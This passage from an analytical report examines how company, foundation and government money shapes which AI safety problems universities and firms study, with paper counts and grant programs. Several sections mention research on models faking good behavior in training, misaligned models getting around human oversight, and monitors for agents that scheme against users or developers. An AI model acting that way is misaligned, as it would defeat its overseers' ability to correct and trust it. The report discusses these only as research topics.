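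These collaborations are valuable because nobody outside the company could have studied the questions without them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want to ban them, but they want reviewers to give more weight to independent work that uses smaller samples or no experiments. They also support legal rights to data, such as those in the European Union's Digital Services Act.

AI safety researchers depend somewhat less on companies than social media researchers do, because they can download many language models and examine them without asking anyone. But developers still control their unreleased models, most training data, and records of how people use their products. Academics can therefore study why a downloaded model gives a dangerous answer more easily than how often customers receive one. Access to usage records could steer research, much as access to Novartis's databases might have at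 Berkeley.

### Accurate research that distracts

*Industrial Distraction* (Freeborn and O'Connor, 2025) explains how a company can gain by funding or publicizing accurate research on one cause of a problem to draw attention away from its own product. Coca-Cola, for example, supported research on exercise and obesity, and funded a group that promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight. The company didn't have to deny that sugary drinks cause weight gain.

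They show with a small model that this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a person thinks there is a 60 percent chance that sugary drinks are driving up obesity and a 40 percent chance that inactivity is. The chance of a rise in obesity would be 10 percent if neither were true, 80 percent if one were, and 90 percent if both were.

1. The person learns that obesity has risen. Both explanations become more likely. Belief in the role of drinks rises from 60 to 77 percent, and belief in the role of inactivity from 40 to 52 percent.
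2. Good research then proves that inactivity is a cause. The rise in obesity now needs less explaining, and belief in the role of drinks falls to 63 percent:

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.54 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 0.63

The person now has less reason to support a tax on soda, even though the research contained no claims about drinks.

Freeborn and O'Connor argue that accurate information can make beliefs less accurate when a company picks which information people receive, because people then hear too much about one cause and too little about the other. The exercise research isn't the problem by itself. In the model, equally good research on drinks would undo the effect, because proof that drinks are a cause would raise a person's belief in that cause to 100 percent, whatever they thought about exercise.

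Companies can also distract people with the side effects of a policy or a supposed remedy. Politicians backed by oil and gas interests have blamed offshore wind turbines for whale deaths, and tobacco companies sold filtered cigarettes as healthier. Promoting a remedy usually requires false or exaggerated claims, since a remedy that worked would remove the harm.

The social media results partly fit the idea. Research on why people share false headlines is about users, while research on platform dynamics is more likely to be about the product. But a company may fund work on misinformation because it wants less of it on its platform, and that work may be useful. Freeborn and O'Connor describe companies as using distraction "cynically", but counts of articles are not evidence of motive.

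### A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice

Suppose a company sells a chatbot, and people are harmed after following its wrong medical advice. This happens partly because the chatbot states wrong answers confidently and partly because many users don't check them. The company joins a university safety center and picks "AI literacy" as its research theme, so the center studies how to teach people to check answers.

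This has most features of industrial distraction. The research could be accurate and useful, it deals with a real cause, and it directs attention to users instead of the product. But it would probably have the opposite effect on beliefs. In the obesity example, either cause could do most of the damage alone. Here, the harm mostly requires both a wrong answer and a user who doesn't check it.

Suppose the chance that harm rises is 90 percent if wrong answers are common and users rarely check them, and 10 percent otherwise. As before, a person starts out 60 percent sure that wrong answers are common and 40 percent sure that users rarely check. Seeing harm rise makes this person 86 percent sure that wrong answers are common. If sponsored research then proves that users rarely check, that figure rises to 93 percent, so someone who reasons well would blame the chatbot more after reading the research.

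The company could still benefit, without misleading anyone about the cause of the harm, if the center studies one remedy more than another. If the center publishes ten good studies on teaching users and one on training the chatbot to admit uncertainty, a regulator looking for a well-tested remedy will find user education. Changing the chatbot might prevent more harm, but few people would have measured how much more.

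The best clue to the company's intentions would be how it treats research on its own product. Distraction would be an unlikely motive if the company also gave the center access to study how training affects wrong answers and let it publish the results. It would be a much more plausible motive if the company paid generously for user education but refused that access. Either way, the center could protect its mix of topics by reserving some unrestricted money for research on the chatbot itself.

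Torc's interest in Stanford doesn't fit the pattern, because stress tests look for faults in the driving system the company intends to sell. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that carmakers once resisted safety regulation by blaming drivers and pedestrians. A truck company would do something similar if it paid a safety center to study only the mistakes of other road users.

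## Which AI safety problems companies and universities publish on

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish safety research, and the problems they choose are a rough guide to what they would want universities to study. If their money influences what academics study, academic topics should resemble company topics more than they otherwise would. Counting papers can show how similar the topics are, but not what academics would have studied without the money.

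### What AI developers have a reason to study

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They defined safety research as work on how to develop AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. This definition leaves out most work on bias, privacy and systems already in use. They then asked what a company would gain from each kind of research through a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or more useful products.

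| Problem | Papers | What a company gains or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | More helpful chatbots that offend fewer people |
| Interpretability | 19 | Insight that may improve models, and appeal to technical recruits |
| Robustness | 10 | Sales for high-stakes uses such as surgery and driving |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and customers |
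| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Limits on it could make AI agents less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | Fewer false answers |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 | Little benefit to current products |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Lower risk of misuse, but no more useful a model |
| Model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave) | 1 | Possible alarm, regulation and lawsuits |
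| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | Little credit or blame, because failures are hard to trace to one company |
| Control (preventing harm by a model that may be misaligned) | 0 | Little publicity, and awkward questions about the model |

The four largest categories make up 86 percent of the papers. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They did not expect incentives to shift strongly toward model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and suggested that these might progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or universities. If a company's work on model organisms shows how its models can deceive people, the company might be easier to sue, since a court could find that it knew of the danger.

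Incentives don't explain everything in the table. Interpretability came second although its commercial benefits are indirect, and Anthropic wrote most of those papers. Delaney and colleagues thought this might reflect Anthropic's history and values more than any incentive companies share. The zero for multi-agent safety is misleading, because DeepMind has a team that works on interactions between AI systems. The count excluded the team's papers for reasons such as a first author from another institution or a title without the right keywords.

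Companies also don't publish all of their research. They have good reason to withhold work on robustness, because publishing it could teach attackers how to get around a defense, and less reason to withhold work on interpretability. Companies therefore probably do more robustness research, relative to interpretability, than their published papers suggest.

The companies that belong to Stanford's Center for AI Safety have different interests from AI developers. The center was founded on verification work, which is close to safety by design. A chatbot company gains little from formal proofs while its current methods keep producing better models, but a truck company that has to convince regulators its vehicles will stop in time has much more to gain. A center could therefore follow its sponsors' interests closely and still study very different problems from Anthropic or OpenAI.

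### Five companies and six universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the two sides directly. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The team found and sorted the papers in five steps:

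1. They searched OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 that mentioned terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer", and added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave 9,439 papers.
2. They kept papers that contained at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "evaluation". About half remained.
3. They had an OpenAI model judge whether each paper was really about safety or reliability, which left 1,178.
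4. They had an OpenAI model assign each of these to one of eight topics, based on its title and abstract.
5. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. A paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

After the last step, the universities had more papers on safety and reliability than the companies (438 compared with 255). But such papers made up a larger share of the companies' work (17 percent of 1,527 papers, compared with 12 percent of the universities' 3,578).

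Charts by Strauss and colleagues, which don't list percentages, show that the companies published most on testing and evaluation, followed by alignment, privacy and security, interpretability, and ethics and bias. They published least on the risks of deployed products, policy, and the safety of AI agents. The companies differed most from the universities in ethics and bias, which accounted for much more of the universities' influence, measured by citations, than of the companies'.

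Ethics and bias ranked fifth of eight topics among the companies' papers and third by citations, so the claim in the study's summary that this research "now only receives attention from academic researchers" is too strong for the period as a whole. But the companies' interest in the topic did fade, while their work on alignment and on testing grew quickly between 2020-22 and 2023-25, even though the second period was nine months shorter because it ended in March 2025.

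This change may partly reflect what companies publish rather than what they study. Most of the institutions seem to have published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and the drop was largest at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back research for competitive reasons. If a company stops releasing papers on the faults of its products but keeps releasing papers on alignment, the mix of topics it publishes on changes even though its researchers are still studying the same problems.

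The study compares the two periods only for the companies. Without the same figures for the universities, it cannot show whether academics followed the companies, shifted before them, or acted independently. All six universities also have extensive dealings with technology companies, so the study cannot compare them with universities that have few such ties.

Giving each paper a single topic also affected the results. The classifier put several papers on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, under alignment. Those papers could equally have counted as research on deployed products, where the companies' publication record looks weakest.

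### Problems in products already on sale

Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers, not just those about safety, for words linked to eight areas where deployed AI could do harm. Only 6 percent of the universities' papers and 4 percent of the companies' matched any of them. The rates in the table below are the study's counts divided by the total number of papers from each group.

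| Area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addictive features | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
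| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate. This fits Delaney and colleagues' argument that companies prefer safety research that also makes their products more useful, since a chatbot that invents fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell. Without accuracy, the figures are about 5 percent for the universities and 3 percent for the companies, which is a wider gap.

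The companies published 8 papers on misinformation. At the universities' rate, they would have published about 23. Misinformation mostly harms people other than the paying customer, so a company has less commercial reason to study it. In social media research, by contrast, industry ties were more common than expected in work on misinformation sharing, perhaps because that work dealt with users' behavior rather than the company's own system.

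The medical gap is weaker evidence. The search terms included words such as "hospital" and "clinician", and several of these universities have medical schools whose doctors write papers about AI in their hospitals. Only 26 percent of the medical papers counted as safety research. Companies could publish less about hospitals because they don't run them.

Universities overlooked some of the same problems as companies. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group about addiction to AI systems or about relationships with them, although families had already sued the company behind Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. *Brainrot* (2026) reports a similar gap at leading AI conferences, where 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking and mental health, such as addiction and the loss of skills.

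AI developers have an obvious reason to avoid studying addiction, but companies may not be why universities publish little on it. Addiction studies need volunteers, ethical approval and months of observation, and machine learning conferences mostly reward faster work on models. Psychologists and doctors may also publish on addiction in journals that these counts don't cover.

### Newer counts from AI conferences

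*Whose Safety?* has the most recent count by topic, covering 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. It doesn't separate university papers from company papers, but too many people publish at these conferences for three companies to account for most of the total. The table compares it with Delaney and colleagues' count, though the categories match only approximately because the two studies defined them differently.

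| Problem | Three AI companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, alignment training and oversight | 31 (39%) | 511 (23%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 761 (35%) |
| Robustness and red-teaming | 10 (13%) | 549 (25%) |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | 102 (5%) |
| Safety by design or theory of agents | 2 (3%) | 37 (2%) |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
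| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 19 (1%) |
| Control | 0 | 2 (0.1%) |

The same four groups make up 86 percent of the companies' papers and 88 percent of the conference papers. The three problems that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect make up 4 percent of the companies' papers and 3 percent of the conference papers. If universities had set out to fill the gaps the companies left, the conference share should have been much higher.

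*Whose Safety?* found part of this resemblance because of how it defined safety. It deliberately used the narrow definition in AI developers' policies, which would probably exclude work such as proofs about small networks.

A broader search finds work that resembles traditional engineering safety much more than OpenAI's publications do. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped the terms that appear together in peer-reviewed safety papers and found four clusters. One centers on keeping agents within constraints in uncertain, changing environments, and another reflects growing interest in cybersecurity. A third features older methods, such as random forests and support vector machines, which have little to do with chatbots.

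Safety papers under the narrow definition rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of accepted papers. Over the same years, AI ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, so across the whole field, safety research appears to have added to ethics research more than it displaced it. Ethics research might still have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many students. Ethics papers' share of all papers at the machine learning and language conferences fell to 4.2 percent in 2025.

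Safety's rise was less dramatic under a broader definition. *Brainrot* counts about 600 safety papers (9 percent of the total) in 2022 and more than 2,000 (12 percent) in 2025. By choosing between the two definitions, a researcher could argue either that company money had transformed the field or that it hadn't.

### How many AI papers companies pay for

Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgments in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences to measure company funding. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10 percent of the papers acknowledged company money and 51 percent acknowledged only public or nonprofit money. The company share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Despite "Big Tech" in the title, the count covers any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit, including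 companies much smaller than Google.

Companies funded 11 percent of papers on language processing and 10 percent of those on machine learning, the two highest rates among the five subfields. Of all company-funded papers, 31 percent were on language processing, 27 percent on computer vision, and 3 percent on web search and information retrieval. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) similarly found that companies were particularly interested in vision and language, the areas that deep learning had changed most.

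Company-funded papers drew on fairly similar fields to other papers. The ten fields they cited most received 77 percent of their citations, compared with 75 percent for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72 percent for papers with no funding. Papers with public or nonprofit funding leaned more toward theory. But these fields are broad, such as linguistics and signal processing, and a paper on making a chatbot safer could count as "artificial intelligence" along with one on increasing its sales.

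If companies fund only 10 percent of a field's papers, there is a limit to how much direct funding alone could change the field. Suppose half of all papers without company money are on topics that companies favor, compared with 80 percent of papers with it. Those topics would make up 53 percent of the field (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 80), only 3 percentage points more than if company-funded papers had the same mix of topics as the rest. The indirect effect could be larger because other researchers build on company-funded papers. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

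The 10 percent figure may not hold for safety research. Gnewuch and colleagues did not count safety papers separately, and they left out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because their database did not include it. Their data also end in 2022, and 93 percent of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?* appeared after that. The share of current safety research that companies pay for is therefore essentially unknown.

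Acknowledgments also leave out a lot of funding. Authors forget to mention funders, and they may not think of free computing time or early access to a model as funding. In the social media study, even public records omitted most of the company funding that journal editors listed on their CVs. Memberships are especially easy to miss, because a student paid from pooled fees may thank the center without naming its members.

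Studies of personal ties produce much higher numbers. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined professors' financial ties to large technology companies and compared the companies' relationship with universities to that of the tobacco industry. Gnewuch and colleagues cite earlier research in which 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with such ties. This figure and the 10 percent figure can both be correct, because a tie may be an old grant or a former job that had nothing to do with the paper.

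The comparison with tobacco is a useful warning about how companies can gain influence over a field, but counts of professors' ties to technology companies can't show that those companies have used influence in the same way. Tobacco companies' internal documents revealed what they wanted from the research they funded. The published counts of AI papers don't include comparable evidence of motives or show what the professors would have studied without those ties.

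### Other reasons for the similar topics

Academics and companies could study similar topics because both choose problems they have the resources to work on. An industry affiliation gives an academic computing power, data and higher pay, according to Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*. Academics without one have to choose problems that need less computing power and data. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits universities well because it doesn't require the largest models and produces papers that are easy to publish. A student can download a model and examine its internals on modest equipment. Even without company funding, these advantages could explain why interpretability is the largest safety topic at the conferences.

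Lack of access could also explain some of the missing research on deployed products, since AI companies control the records of how people use them. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships usually give researchers tightly limited access and that the company has to approve what they publish. Foundation funding wouldn't remove those limits.

But access can't be the whole explanation, because ethics researchers face the same barriers and still study people and deployed systems more often. *Whose Safety?* found that 4.8 percent of ethics papers used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 0.8 percent of safety papers, and that 9.8 percent used data from human participants, compared with 1.1 percent. Ethics researchers may have had systems that were easier to study, such as hiring software and medical algorithms that public bodies use. Even so, few safety researchers recruit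 volunteers to talk to a chatbot, which they can do without asking its developer.

The prospect of a company job gives students another reason to choose the same topics as companies. Gnewuch and colleagues cite a study in which a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. A doctoral student who hopes to work at Anthropic, which publishes heavily on interpretability, has a good reason to write a thesis on it even if Anthropic gives the university no money. A university couldn't prevent this form of company influence by changing the terms of its memberships.

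Joint work with companies may have become a smaller part of AI research, which makes it a less likely explanation for why companies and universities publish on similar topics. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorted AI preprints by their authors' employers. Among papers with identifiable employers, the share written jointly by universities and companies fell from 31 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in 2025, although the number of joint papers more than doubled. The study could not identify employers for 30 percent of papers in 2022 and 37 percent in 2025, so the fall might not be real. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly few papers written jointly by universities and the companies they studied.

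Fashion probably explains much of the timing. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which analyzed five large conferences from 2017 to 2025, found that AI topics tend to change in sudden jumps instead of growing steadily. Safety fits that pattern, with the number of papers in *Whose Safety?* rising from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous. Students, companies, journalists and governments became interested at about the same time. A membership at one university center can't explain a jump across ten conferences, though company grants may have helped some researchers join in faster.

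Finally, companies and academics may agree about what matters. Researchers first developed training from human feedback as a safety technique, and companies adopted it widely because it also made chatbots much more helpful. Strauss and colleagues point out that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies later refine, so universities can influence companies too. They also argue that concern about human extinction shaped the companies' research first and later spread to universities through centers such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Stanford's HAI. Their paper counts don't test this claim, but if it is right, academics and companies chose similar problems because they had read the same books and feared the same outcomes.

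Joint research could also reflect good judgment about which problems are worth solving. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier analysis in which papers universities and companies wrote together were more likely than others to produce novel and important knowledge. But strong researchers may be more likely to attract company partners, so the partnerships may not have caused the difference.

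These explanations are easier to tell apart for some topics than for others. Interpretability and red-teaming are cheap to study with downloaded models, useful for getting a job and fashionable, which is enough to explain their popularity at universities without sponsors' influence. Misinformation is a better topic for detecting steering by sponsors. Companies publish little on it and universities publish much more, so a fall in misinformation research at universities that had just gained an AI developer as a sponsor would be hard to explain by fashion alone.

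None of these studies links a membership or a company grant to the topics of a particular safety center. A first attempt could use the funding data and code that Gnewuch and colleagues have released, along with the method in *Whose Safety?* for sorting papers by topic. A researcher could extend the funding data past 2022, add NeurIPS papers, and compare each author's topics before and after their first company-funded paper with those of similar authors who never had one. To include memberships, the researcher would also need centers to disclose which students and projects the fees supported.

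## How foundations and governments choose safety themes

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, published a list of 21 research areas and offered about $40 million for work on them. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its staff chose the problems, marked their favorites and told applicants which ones to avoid. Members of Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which has also received money from Open Philanthropy, have much less power over the center's themes.

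### Open Philanthropy's favorites

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) sorted 21 research areas into five groups. Its staff were especially keen on eight of the areas and set a high bar for proposals in three.

| Group | Areas | Favorites | High bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Testing whether misaligned models could get around human oversight |
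| Sophisticated misbehavior | 5 | 2 | 0 | Finding out when a model fakes good behavior during training |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internals to monitor or change what it does |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the probability of very rare misbehavior |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | New plans for aligning systems far more capable than people |

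The 21 areas all address Open Philanthropy's worry that AI systems might develop goals nobody gave them, first in agents about as capable as people and later in far more capable ones. Open Philanthropy said it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to these scenarios. None of the areas covers discrimination, privacy or addiction to chatbots.

Researchers could propose topics that weren't on Open Philanthropy's list, but the foundation said it would give priority to those that were. It also admitted that the list leaned toward subjects its grant evaluators knew well. A professor with a good idea in a field the evaluators didn't know would therefore have had a harder time getting funded, even if nobody at the foundation objected to the field.

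Applicants began with a 300-word summary. If the staff liked it, they asked for a full proposal and aimed to decide within about two months. For small grants, a short video call could be enough. The call for proposals doesn't mention outside peer review, so the people who picked the themes probably also picked most of the projects.

Grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, and projects would typically last six months to two years. Myers estimates that it takes an extra $1.2 million a year to get an established scientist to shift topic slightly, which only the largest of these grants could cover.

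Open Philanthropy also wanted researchers to switch into safety. In its call for proposals, it encouraged people who had barely thought about these topics to apply, and said that many researchers had recently made the switch and done useful work. It offered start-up money to new professors and people still looking for a faculty job. This money could have the longest-lasting effect of anything in the call, because it influences what a new laboratory works on.

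The $40 million was planned spending, so a list of the grants by area would be better evidence of the call's effect. A later Coefficient Giving *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline in January 2026, covered AI governance and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

### A Berkeley center with five-year grants

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2021, it added about $11.4 million for another five years. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the center, wanted machines to learn people's preferences by watching them, instead of pursuing a fixed goal that someone might have specified badly.

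One of the center's best-known results concerns an off switch. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops only bad plans, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. A robot that is unsure what its owner wants therefore has a reason not to disable the switch, provided the owner judges plans well.

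This looks like selection, because the foundation chose someone who already shared its concern. Russell had published on inferring goals from behavior in 2000 and had warned about advanced AI before the center opened. The foundation's funding let him hire students, some of whom might otherwise have worked on robotics or games. If so, it redirected newcomers, which leaves little trace in publication records.

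Unlike a yearly membership, a five-year grant can also pay for a student's whole doctorate.

### Donors' money, government reviewers

Open Philanthropy had much less control over *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Science Foundation (NSF) program it supported. NSF planned to spend $20 million on the program over two fiscal years, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant, a quarter of the planned total.

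NSF ran the peer review and made the decisions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation behind it, could observe the process and read proposals, unsigned reviews and panel summaries. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid.

The donors may have had more influence on the call for proposals, which NSF based on the three organizations' shared goals. Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and support the claim with tests or proofs. NSF excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. As with the chip consortium's list of needs, reviewers could not bring back a subject that NSF had left out of the call.

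NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Nine are mainly about robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods for systems that learn, and two are about generative AI. The University of Wisconsin-Madison is developing ways to detect data unlike a system's training data. The University of Virginia is using rare but realistic scenarios to find failures in self-driving software.

Those are close to the two techniques that drew Torc, the truck company, to Stanford, but here government reviewers chose them and no truck company had a vote. A university center that works on vehicle safety may therefore be studying what academics and public funders favor anyway, so its choice of topic is weak evidence that a company steered it.

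The winning projects also look very different from the 2025 list, which required work on language models or ideas that could carry over to them. Part of the difference is probably due to who made the decisions. Timing also explains some of it. NSF issued its call in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, when few professors had built a research program around language models.

NSF gave researchers more time than most of the other funders. Smaller projects could last three years, and larger ones, with budgets of up to $1.5 million, could last four. The program is now closed. In 2026 NSF and DARPA were seeking ideas for a new program, AI Forge. It has three research thrusts and 15 priority challenges, according to Granted, a company that helps people apply for grants.

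### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project, a fund that mixes public, philanthropic and company money. The fund began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, of which OpenAI had provided £5.6 million, or 21 percent, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the fund.

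The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote its own list of safety themes, *Our priority research areas*. The list covers how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to build systems that don't attempt them. It groups these problems by academic discipline so that an economist or a mathematician can easily find suitable questions. AISI deliberately emphasized areas it thought other safety researchers underrated, but it also welcomes projects outside the list.

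The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out how proposals became grants:

1. AISI researchers, called research sponsors, screened short applications.
2. Each shortlisted team spent about three weeks improving its proposal with a sponsor, who could suggest changes to its scope, goals and methods.
3. A panel that did not include the sponsors reviewed the full applications.
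4. A selection board made the final decisions.

Keeping the sponsors off the panel stopped them from voting for proposals they had helped to write, but they had already influenced what the panel saw.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and made 60 awards, or about 12 rejections for each award. In Sweden, losing applicants moved toward the call's topic as much as winners did. If the same happens here, the project could influence many more researchers than it funds. The effect may be weaker, though, because only 101 applicants wrote a full proposal.

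Some winners are applying methods they already knew from other work to a new problem, which should take them much less effort than learning a new field. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing whether a training method that Silverstein had helped develop makes models more predictable.

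AISI expected teams to have the necessary skills already, so it recommended projects of only four to six months and would not pay for training. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, but a six-month project is too short to support a doctoral student from start to finish.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money did not influence the selection but paid for more of the projects that had already passed review. If so, OpenAI added research without choosing its direction, since others had decided which projects would be funded next. This account is plausible because the company joined after applications had closed. Still, the 2025 rules allowed some unnamed funders to also score proposals by their own methods. Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, and it is unclear from the published rules whether they helped choose the themes.

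Public support has been less steady than it looked. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round of grants in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected to open it that summer. AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although it still expects to offer other academic grants.

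The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also run smaller programs. According to its *Grants*, the Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project for work on subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse, and a separate program chose 20 projects on risks to systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. The Challenge Fund asked for research that would not happen without its money, but applicants have every reason to claim this whether or not it is true.

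### A fund that the AI developers now manage

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and in October 2023 they and several philanthropic partners set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

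In December 2025 the fund announced 11 grants totaling more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluating AI agents, and synthetic content such as faked images. Four of the grantees are universities: Caltech, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto.

Judging by their titles, most of the projects deal with biological threats, cybersecurity or other large-scale harm, and none is clearly about synthetic content. Every developer could use better tests for dangerous abilities, so these projects meet the kind of shared needs that the chip companies listed. Such tests can also embarrass the sponsors. For example, the fund supported a test of whether AI models could help people do dangerous laboratory work with viruses, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest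 from the FMF*, and a high score would reflect badly on the company that built the model.

Pooled company money can support problems that the companies themselves publish little about. Two of the 11 funded projects study groups of interacting AI agents, and a third is building monitors to catch agents that scheme against their users or developers. Delaney and colleagues found no papers by three leading developers on either multi-agent safety or control. However, the philanthropic partners may be partly responsible for the choice of these projects.

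The fund plans to spend its remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, and the association of developers will presumably decide which bottlenecks are urgent.

### A safety-testing organization at Northwestern

Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) began in February 2022 with $7 million over three years from Underwriters Laboratories, an organization long known for testing product safety. That is about $2.3 million a year, three times the estimated fees at Stanford's safety center. The sponsor and the university jointly lead the center's research and operations, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Northwestern Launches Research Hub for AI Safety, Equity* (2022). This arrangement gives Underwriters Laboratories more formal power than most company members have.

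The Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) funds teams at about ten universities, according to UL Research Institutes' *CASMI Wins 2024 Chicago Innovation Award* (2024). It chooses projects that answer questions in its own research roadmap. CASMI's *Projects* includes work at New York University on biased data and at MIT on tracking where data came from. Northwestern Engineering's *Funding New Research to Operationalize Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a second group of projects, which included work on safe and compassionate recommendations for people with mental illnesses.

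These are harms to people who use AI or whose data it processes. They got little attention from AI developers or in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, so a sponsor with a large role in running a center has broadened the range of safety research, at least compared with those two.

The sponsor's wider organization has a financial interest in the subject. UL Solutions sells safety certification for AI products, and SecurityInfoWatch's *UL Solutions Unveils New Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* describes it as the for-profit arm of Underwriters Laboratories. A certifier needs tests it can repeat on many products, and CASMI aims to develop repeatable processes for finding and reducing the harms of machine learning.

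A certifier has less reason than a chatbot company to avoid bad news, because it can charge for a test whether the product passes or fails. Customers would stop paying, though, for a test that nothing could pass. A certifier also has more reason to favor research on harms that a laboratory can measure over research on harms, such as job losses, that no certificate could prevent. There is no sign that UL Solutions chose any of the center's projects.

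The original three years ended in early 2025. In June 2026, the center's website still named UL Research Institutes, the nonprofit side of the organization, as its sponsor, but the amount of the later support does not seem to be public.

### How these funders compare with company members

| Funder | Money | Themes | Who chooses projects | Length of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Stanford's safety center | About $750,000 a year (estimate) | Member picks one or two | Faculty, under Stanford's policy | Renewed yearly |
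| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million planned | 21 areas, with some exceptions | Foundation staff | Typically 6 months to 2 years |
| NSF's program | $20 million planned | Broad, with some exclusions | NSF, after peer review | Up to 3 or 4 years |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Long list, other ideas welcome | Selection board | 4 to 6 months recommended |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | Four subjects in the 2025 round | The fund, which the developers' association manages | Not given |
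| Northwestern's center | $7 million over 3 years | Center's roadmap | Center, led jointly with its sponsor | 3 years at first |

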